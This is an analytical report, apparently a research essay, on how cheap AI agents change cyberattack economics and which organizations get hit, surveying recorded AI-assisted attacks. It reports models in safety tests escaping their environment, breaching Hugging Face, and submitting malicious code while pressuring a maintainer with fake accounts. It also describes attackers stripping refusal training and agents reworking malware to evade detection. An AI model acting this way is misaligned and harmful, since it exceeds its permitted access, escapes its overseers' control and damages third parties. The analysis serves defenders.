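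*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) uses medical tests to illustrate how hard it is to pick out rare cases. A mammogram detects about 94% of cancers and wrongly flags about 6.5% of healthy people. Suppose one firm in 100 is a good target, and a criminal can spot such firms as accurately as a mammogram detects cancer. About one firm in eight on the criminal's list would be a good target. Attacking every firm on the list would lose money at $2,000 per attempt but make a profit at $168.

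Attackers would still have to choose their targets, because spending $168 on every British business with 1 to 49 employees would cost about $231 million. A criminal would probably scan for exposed systems first, which costs very little per address, and send the agent only to the most promising ones.

Attackers would also still compete with each other. If agents are cheap, several gangs may break into the same firm, and the last may find that it has already paid another gang. This lowers each gang's average income, but the firm is still harmed.

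### Four conditions for early prey

The calculation suggests which organizations attackers with agents would go for first. Four conditions make an organization attractive:

- **It is reachable from the internet.** An exposed login page or remote-access device gives an agent somewhere to start without bribing anyone or visiting the building, which keeps *c* low.
- **Its weaknesses are already public.** An agent that can use a known flaw doesn't have to discover one, so attempts are cheaper and *p* is higher.
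- **Nobody is watching.** The agent can make mistakes and try again, which raises *p*.
- **It is under pressure to pay.** An organization that cannot bear a long interruption, and has money, raises *V*. It may also pay after less negotiation, which lowers *m*.

The conditions reinforce one another because the attacker's average gain is the probability of success, *p*, multiplied by the profit from a success. A firm that is easy to enter but offers no profit is a poor target, and so is a rich firm that the agent can't get into.

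The table compares six types of organization, using evidence from the earlier sections. The British figures are from DSIT's survey. The sources measure different things, so percentages in some rows can't be compared with those in others.

| Organization | Reachable from the internet | Weaknesses already public | Nobody watching | Pressure to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro firm | Mainly through cloud accounts; 43% use two-factor authentication | Few machines, many of which may update themselves | Common; 44% have an outside security provider | Can pay little, and most firms keep backups |
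| Medium firm | Through accounts, remote access and edge devices; 79% use two-factor authentication | 56% have a 14-day update policy | 20% monitor neither systems nor users, and others may not do so at night | Has money, and loses more while work stops |
| Hospital | 89% of Claroty's clients have a medical device with a ransomware-linked flaw and an insecure connection | 99% of those clients have a medical device with a known exploited vulnerability | Uncommon in large hospitals; rural ones may have one or two IT workers | Very high, because delays can harm patients |
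| Council | Many public services, sometimes on a shared network | 35% of American local governments in a 2023 self-assessment met the recommended level | Likely where one employee does all the IT work | High for essential services, but Atlanta and Baltimore refused to pay |
| School | Mainly through staff and pupil accounts; nearly 90% of British schools use two-factor authentication | 45% of primary and 62% of secondary schools have a 14-day update policy | Likely outside school hours | Closures and pupils' records create pressure, but budgets are small |
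| Large enterprise | Thousands of accounts and many devices; 90% use two-factor authentication | 73% have a 14-day update policy, but there is far more to update | Rare; 91% monitor systems or users | Can pay a lot, though 76% have an incident response plan |

Small hospitals without night cover seem the most exposed, because they can meet all four conditions. Medium-sized firms that nobody monitors are nearly as exposed. They face less public pressure than hospitals, but there are thousands of them, and a week without orders or invoices can cost them far more than a modest ransom.

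Councils are harder to judge as targets. Many have weak security and run services that residents need every day, but some refuse to pay even when recovery costs hundreds of times more than the ransom. A criminal who expected every council to refuse would have little reason to attack one for a ransom, although stolen records might still be worth something. British state schools look somewhat safer than their budgets suggest, because they have good sign-in controls and little money for a ransom.

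An AI agent's ability to move through a network matters little against micro firms that keep everything in the cloud. If criminals get into such a firm's email, cheap AI might still help them by reading the messages and writing a convincing false invoice to the firm's customers.

Large enterprises will remain targets because a single payment can cover the cost of thousands of failed attempts. Criminals could already justify spending a lot to break into these companies, so cheaper attacks matter less there than more capable ones.

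Organizations within each row differ at least as much as the rows differ from one another. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that a divide would grow over the next two years between organizations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind. Two 60-person firms could fall on opposite sides of that divide if only one has a monitoring service.

### Why a noisy agent loses less where nobody is watching

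An agent may try hundreds of actions that don't work, and many of them would set off an alarm in a well-run network. But in a network without active defenders, a failed action costs the attacker little more than the tokens it uses. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the income.

Detection raises the attacker's expected costs. Suppose a defender catches the agent with probability *q* on each attempt, and being caught costs the attacker *L* through the loss of the foothold, the rented servers and perhaps the account with the AI company. The smallest worthwhile payment becomes *m* + (*c* + *qL*)/*p*. The table uses the earlier 30% success rate and $1,000 of labour, and assumes that being caught costs $5,000.

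| Chance of being caught | Smallest worthwhile payment at $2,000 per attempt | At $168 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, nobody watching | $8,000 | $1,893 |
| 50%, active defenders | $16,000 | $9,893 |

With these numbers, a monitored firm facing cheap agents is a worse target than an unmonitored firm was when each attempt cost $2,000. Monitoring probably has a larger effect than this, because catching an agent early also lowers its chance of success. But monitoring only helps if someone responds to the alerts, so a firm where nobody does belongs in the first row.

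An attacker could instead make the agent slower and more careful. This would reduce *q* but take more time and tokens. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between two generations of OpenAI's models in its tests, so for now this option seems less effective than you would expect from the models' other skills.

### Which models attackers can use

Criminals cannot freely use the strongest models, because the developers run them on their own computers. The developers can train the models to refuse harmful requests, and can also screen requests, monitor accounts and ban users. If these safeguards stopped nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks, the success rate in the example would fall from 30% to 3%. The smallest worthwhile payment would then rise from $1,560 to $6,600, even if each attempt still cost $168. Creating new accounts after each ban would add to that cost.

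Criminals can avoid all of this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on private machines. The developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies, and users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. These models are less capable than closed ones, so it matters how far behind they are.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on its cyber ranges, then looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

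| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The longer lag on the range is weaker evidence, because AISI has only a few ranges. It is also hard to tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

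If open-weight models continued to lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. One could match GPT-6.2 Astra's November result on Zero Energy between March and June 2027. These dates are only a simple projection, and AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

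A model doesn't have to be near the frontier to be profitable, however. AISI put the price of a full-length attempt on a range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Suppose a model that costs $1.19 per attempt can take over only one network in 100. Each success then costs $119 in attempts. The much stronger model in the earlier example cost $168 per attempt and succeeded 30% of the time, so each success cost $560. The weaker model might therefore be the better choice for a criminal with a long list of poorly defended firms, though it might never succeed against a bank.

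### Why small victims may still not be worth the trouble

A criminal gang can add AI agents much faster than it can add people to handle the victims. Someone has to answer the owner's messages, agree on a price, and move the money without leading the police to the gang. Herley found a similar bottleneck in bank fraud. Stolen passwords were plentiful, but turning them into cash required "money mules", people who pass on stolen money, often without knowing where it came from. A mule was useful only once or twice before the bank began to reverse the transfers.

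A gang with limited labour looks for the victims who pay the most per hour of work. Suppose it can handle 50 paying victims a year, and each success costs it $1,560 in attempts and labour. It would earn $72,000 a year from micro firms that pay $3,000 each, or about $2.4 million from medium firms that pay $50,000 each. Micro firms would be profitable to attack, but the gang would ignore them as long as it could find enough medium ones. Cheap AI agents help it find those medium firms, so the smallest firms might see little change at first.

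*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how AI might change cyber attacks. One of its ransomware scenarios assumes a 6.4% success rate and a ransom of $165,000. If every successful attack led to a payment, the average attempt would bring in $10,560. An attacker could spend thousands of dollars on each attempt and still make a profit, which suggests that victims of this kind were worth attacking before AI made attempts cheaper.

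A rise in attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The reasons given included a greater risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, and most of the estimates came from language models acting as experts. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, they expected AI to increase the total risk by much more than the models did.

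The argument from scarce labour is convincing for existing gangs but less so for newcomers. An income of $72,000 would disappoint a gang that can earn millions, but it might attract someone who previously lacked the skill to attack anyone. Some of the labour may also become cheaper. *Ransomware 3.0* points out that a model can write a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files, and an agent could presumably handle much of the negotiation. Laundering seems harder to automate because it involves banks, exchanges and other parties that may refuse or report the payment.

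How much small victims can pay is also uncertain. *Ransomware 3.0* cites an average payout of more than $2 million in 2025, while Verizon reported a median of about $140,000. A few very large payments can produce such a high average, so it is almost useless for estimating what a dental practice would pay.

### Spies and saboteurs

States often attack for reasons other than money, so the break-even calculation doesn't describe them well. A spy who wants the plans for one submarine gains nothing from a dentist's weak password. The plans may be worth millions to the spy's government, which doesn't need to turn them into cash, so even a very expensive attack can be worthwhile. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to make little difference to such attackers, who already had all the resources they needed. They based this on the models of early 2025, which were worse than human experts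 at finding and exploiting flaws.

Ranking targets by profit would miss much of the danger to hospitals, water companies and other critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, Horne said that three-quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals, electricity, water and finance, could be traced to hostile states. However, officials may investigate and attribute these attacks more thoroughly than attacks on ordinary firms.

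The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. This suggests that states will keep their existing priorities but also attack lower-priority targets. A minor supplier to a defence company might not have justified a week of a skilled hacker's time, but it could be worth attacking if the attack costs only a few hundred dollars in computing.

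A target can also be both easy to attack and valuable. In 2024, a Russian state-backed group attacked water and waste facilities in two small American towns. The towns were presumably not rich targets, but their services mattered and their defences were probably modest. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an NCSC assessment that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale by 2028. Martin reports that the agency also considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by then. A hospital with old equipment could therefore attract both a state that wants to cause disruption and a gang that wants a quick payment.

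## Who has been hit in recorded AI-assisted attacks

If attackers who use AI agents look for easy and profitable victims, small hospitals without security cover at night and medium-sized firms that nobody monitors should be among the first victims. Recorded attacks allow only a partial test of this prediction, because investigators often publish the victims' sectors and how the attacker found them, but hardly ever say how many people the victims employ or whether anyone was monitoring their networks.

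The AI's share of the work also varied widely. Some attackers used a model mainly to write plans and tools, while others gave agents a goal and collected the results later.

### Attackers who searched for weak points

One of the first well-documented cases is an extortion campaign from the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how a criminal used Claude Code, its AI coding tool, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month. The organizations included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. The criminal stole files and threatened to publish them, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

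The criminal chose targets by scanning for weak systems. Claude checked thousands of remote-access devices around the world and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and type of technology. This probably explains why the victims included organizations as different as a religious institution and a defence contractor, since both may own such a device. Claude also helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen data and worked out ransom amounts from the victims' finances, but a person directed the operation throughout.

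The list of sectors fits the prediction fairly well, because hospitals and emergency services are under pressure to pay. But it doesn't show how large the victims were, since a "healthcare provider" can be a rural clinic or a national chain. Most were probably larger than micro firms, because the criminal set the ransom demands after seeing the victims' accounts, and few micro firms could pay $75,000.

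*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, provides better evidence that hygiene affects who gets hurt. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group with limited skills, took over more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The firewalls' owners had left the settings pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited flaws in the firewalls themselves. An organization that followed the Cyber Essentials rules on firewalls and sign-in would have been much harder to break into this way.

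The attacker had left plans and notes on a publicly accessible server, so AWS could also see what went wrong. Attempts to go beyond the simplest methods mostly failed because the victim had installed the relevant fix or closed the connection. The attacker then moved on to easier targets. The attacker described one victim's important systems as "well-protected", so an organization with a badly configured firewall could still limit the damage through good hygiene inside its network. Other victims lost the passwords for all their accounts. The attacker also went after backups, which AWS considers a possible preparation for ransomware.

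The attacker got the plans and much of the software from at least two commercial AI services, but struggled whenever a real network differed from the plan. An agent as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra might not have given up so easily. The campaign therefore shows what good hygiene could stop in early 2026, but the same hygiene may stop less now.

The number of victims is unclear because AWS counted devices rather than organizations. Some groups of firewalls appeared to belong to a single large organization or managed service provider. Ten firewalls at one company would represent one victim, but a provider's firewalls may protect dozens of clients. AWS found no focus on any sector and did not publish the victims' sizes. The campaign is therefore good evidence that organizations with weak sign-in security are compromised first, but much weaker evidence about small organizations in particular.

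Indiscriminate searching can also lead attackers to very large organizations, because even a company with a round-the-clock security team can have a developer who leaves an access key where anyone can find it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. The affiliates' victims included an airline with tens of millions of passenger records, an energy company, and a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data.

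The affiliates also broke into software suppliers to reach their customers. After one break-in, they took data from about 200 customer organizations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A breach at another supplier exposed data from thousands of customers. As in the PowerSchool breach, the customers' own security hygiene made little difference.

Some of the attackers also stole the keys to their victims' AI accounts. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic describes an established trade in such keys, which give criminals free computing and make their activity look like the victim's.

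This trade could make small firms worth robbing even if they can't pay a ransom. Criminals may not bother to extort money from a five-person design studio, but they can use or sell its AI account without speaking to the owner.

### Attackers who chose their victims

Spies usually start with a list of organizations they want to enter. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), human operators selected roughly 30 targets, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

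Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The operators had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

The group evidently picked its 30 targets for what they knew or owned, but weak security may still have determined which ones it managed to enter. Good hygiene can keep an organization off a list of easy targets, and it can stop an attacker who tries to get in. Only the second protection helps a major technology company against a spy who already wants its secrets. Anthropic did not describe how the breached organizations differed from the rest, so the case can't show how much this protection helped.

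Spies also attack modest organizations to reach more valuable targets. In its 2026 account, Anthropic describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone makers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In the process, it broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels, to reach guests with links to Ukraine. Hotel wifi companies have few secrets of their own that would interest a spy, so ranking organizations by the value of their own data would miss victims like these.

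Some attackers choose their victims for political reasons. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. AI agents searched for weaknesses and reviewed code. They ran on stolen keys, so the activist may have paid little or nothing for the computing.

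A success rate of one in three is higher than that of the Chinese campaign, which broke into a handful of its 30 targets, or about one in six if a handful means five. You would expect this difference if think tanks and party offices are easier to break into than major technology companies, but it is weak evidence of that because the attackers, methods and dates also differed.

The activist entered at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for building websites. No fix was available, so prompt patching could not have helped. Anthropic says that none of the operations it studied relied on an entirely new technique, which is consistent with this case because a known kind of attack can exploit an undocumented flaw.

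A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, chose targets for both their value and their weak security. They picked sectors and countries of interest, and AI agents searched these for exposed systems, using the results of each round to widen the next. The group targeted about 50 organizations in education, retail, energy, healthcare, finance, government and other sectors. Its known successes include an education technology company, a retailer and a government agency in Southeast Asia. If agents keep getting cheaper, more spies may work this way, since they no longer have to choose between a short list of valuable targets and a long list of weak ones.

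In the operations Anthropic studied, people usually still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results. Anthropic expects lower costs to make "previously marginal targets viable", which agrees with the break-even calculation. But the victims it describes are mostly governments, well-known industries and technology suppliers, so its cases do not yet show attackers turning to the smallest organizations.

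### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with the public models.

The agent turned out to be an OpenAI model taking a cyber security test. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how the model escaped from its test environment, exploited a zero-day and used stolen credentials to run its own code on Hugging Face's production systems. The case shows what an agent can do to a technology company, but it isn't evidence of which companies criminals prefer, because no human directed the attack.

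Hugging Face noticed the break-in and responded, partly with AI. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so staff turned to GLM, a family of open-weight models. A company full of AI specialists could make that switch quickly, whereas a council's only IT worker might not have known of an alternative.

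This was one of several such incidents. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies.

These accidents are useful evidence because the models were presumably trying to complete a test, using whatever worked, and were not pursuing ransoms or state secrets. Developers can also read the logs of their own tests, so they can establish what the AI did more reliably than a victim who has only the traces on a server. Most of the models needed only basic methods, which suggests that exposed passwords and keys are among the first things an agent will find and use.

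There are only a few cases, though, and the design of each test may have led the model towards certain systems. The Hugging Face case is also a reason not to assume that agents will stop at the easy methods, since a model that can find a zero-day may use one when passwords alone are not enough.

The AI Security Institute reported in October that, in another July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had not restricted the model's internet access. The British accountancy body ICAEW reported in its *Cyber roundup* that the institute considered human review and good security practice critical to limiting the damage. Even a small software project with no security budget can have someone read each contribution before accepting it.

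### The rise in attacks since September 2026

For most of 2026, officials warned about AI-driven attacks that had not yet occurred in large numbers. On September 22, Martin wrote that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. When the NCSC published its annual review on November 3, experts had still seen no such rise in exploitation.

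Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. These frameworks, originally designed for authorized security tests, connect an AI model to hacking tools so that it can run attacks largely by itself.

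In a typical incident, the agents quickly tried one internet-facing service after another. Some attacks knocked services offline, and others gave the attacker a foothold, which agents or people then used to go further. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools are common. The attacks had, however, become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Attackers can combine a free framework with a cheap open-weight model, or buy illegal access to a closed one.

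The November post may be compatible with the earlier statements, though it seems to contradict them. The earlier statements concern the total number of attacks, or how often attackers exploit flaws, while the post concerns attacks that use AI. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month, and the share that use agents grows from 2% to 10%. AI-assisted attacks then rise from 20 to 100, but the total stays at 1,000 if criminals are only automating what they used to do by hand.

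Timing could also explain part of the difference. Victims and investigators need time to work out what happened, so a rise that began in September might not be visible until November. Some of the rise may also come from investigators recognizing more attacks once they know what traces a framework leaves. The NCSC gave no numbers with its "marked rise", so the size of the rise is hard to judge, but better recognition is unlikely to explain all of it because reports came from several sectors.

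The agency's description supports two parts of the prediction, that attackers find organizations through their internet-facing systems and that they use well-known weaknesses. On November 14, Whitehouse had also described the flaws as "low sophistication and well understood" and called this activity the new normal on the internet. The NCSC believes good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

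The agency also reports that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but this helps defenders only if someone reads the alerts. The NCSC warns that future frameworks could emphasize stealth more. The Russian group in Anthropic's account already had agents that checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuilt the software until the products no longer detected it.

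Artex is the framework the NCSC sees most. Martin writes that it was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October 2026, and that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The attackers may have chosen the Commission for its secrets, or their AI agents may have come across one exposed service among many. The use of Artex doesn't settle which, because both kinds of attacker use it. The attack may therefore still fit the theory that weak organizations fall first, even though the Commission is large and prominent.

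### How well the cases fit the prediction

The table compares the main cases. It leaves out the other safety-test incidents and the attacks behind the NCSC's November account, for which there are no victim counts.

| Case | Reported by | Victims or targets | How the attacker chose them | The AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, summer 2025 | Anthropic | At least 17 organizations, including healthcare, emergency services and government | Scans for weak remote-access devices | Helped at every stage, under human direction |
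| Chinese espionage, September 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 targets, a handful breached | People picked valuable organizations | 80–90% of the tactical work |
| Firewall campaign, January–February 2026 | AWS | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Scans for exposed firewalls with weak sign-in | Wrote plans and tools |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–2026 | Anthropic | An airline, an energy company, technology suppliers and their customers | Mostly through exposed or stolen credentials | Nearly all the work in one supplier breach |
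| Political activist, spring 2026 | Anthropic | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Politics | Searched for weaknesses and helped to build tools |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | One technology company | No human chose it | Everything |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Martin | One large public institution | Unclear | Unclear, though the attacker reportedly used Artex |

The cases support the prediction best where attackers searched widely for a way in. Their victims came from many sectors, and each had an exposed device, password or key. The firewall campaign is the strongest example, because the attacker wrote in their notes that they had failed to break into better-protected networks.

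There is less evidence on whether attackers choose victims by their ability to pay. The victims in the 2025 extortion case included hospitals and emergency services, but the firewall campaign did not target any particular sector, and neither AWS nor Anthropic reported how many victims paid. When a criminal scans for targets first and reads the victim's financial records later, ability to pay may affect the size of the demand more than the choice of victim.

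In espionage, by contrast, attackers choose targets for their value, and weak security affects only which of those targets they breach. The activist chose targets for political reasons, so estimating a think tank's ability to pay a ransom would not have predicted that attack.

Large institutions appear in most rows of the table. This is largely consistent with the prediction that large enterprises would remain targets, but it is evidence against the simpler claim that AI attackers mostly target small organizations.

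It is also unclear whether AI has changed who gets hit. Verizon found that ransomware gangs were already searching for weak organizations of every kind. An AI-assisted campaign that does the same may have much the same victims. To detect a change, investigators would need to compare the victims of AI-assisted attacks with those of ordinary attacks in the same months. If small firms made up a growing share of the victims of AI-assisted attacks, that would be good evidence that cheaper attacks are making small firms worth attacking.

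### The victims nobody counts

Suppose agents break into 1,000 small firms and 20 large ones. If 1% of the small firms and half of the large ones discover that an agent was responsible and announce it, the public record will contain ten of each. Small firms would then make up only half of the known victims, even though they were 98% of all victims.

The numbers are invented, but a gap like this is likely. A bank with good logs can see hundreds of sign-in attempts in a few minutes and conclude that no person was typing. A dental practice might notice only that its email has stopped working. Its IT company resets the password and wipes the reception computer, destroying any evidence. Even a practice that reports the attack would probably describe it as a stolen password.

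AI developers can fill part of this gap because they see the attacker's side, but each sees only how its own models are used. They also publish only a small selection of what they find. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 but has described only a few operations in detail. It chose the cases in its September 2026 account because they were notable or new, so the account might omit a more routine crime, such as using Claude to rob 40 small firms with stolen passwords.

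Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines are even harder to see. The NCSC links the recent rise partly to these models. The best-described cases, which mostly involve Claude, may therefore differ from the attacks now growing fastest.

Some biases have the opposite effect. A company that left a password exposed may prefer to blame a sophisticated AI. Anthropic and AWS sell AI services and have an interest in showing that they catch misuse. But their accounts include unflattering details, such as how long a model kept helping an attacker or how often it invented results.

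An attacker's own files are the best source on small victims, because they list organizations that never noticed the attack. AWS found such files by luck, after the attacker left them publicly accessible. If investigators who find or seize similar files published how many victims had fewer than 50 staff, how many were hospitals or councils, and how many had anyone monitoring their networks, researchers could test the prediction properly without any victim being named.
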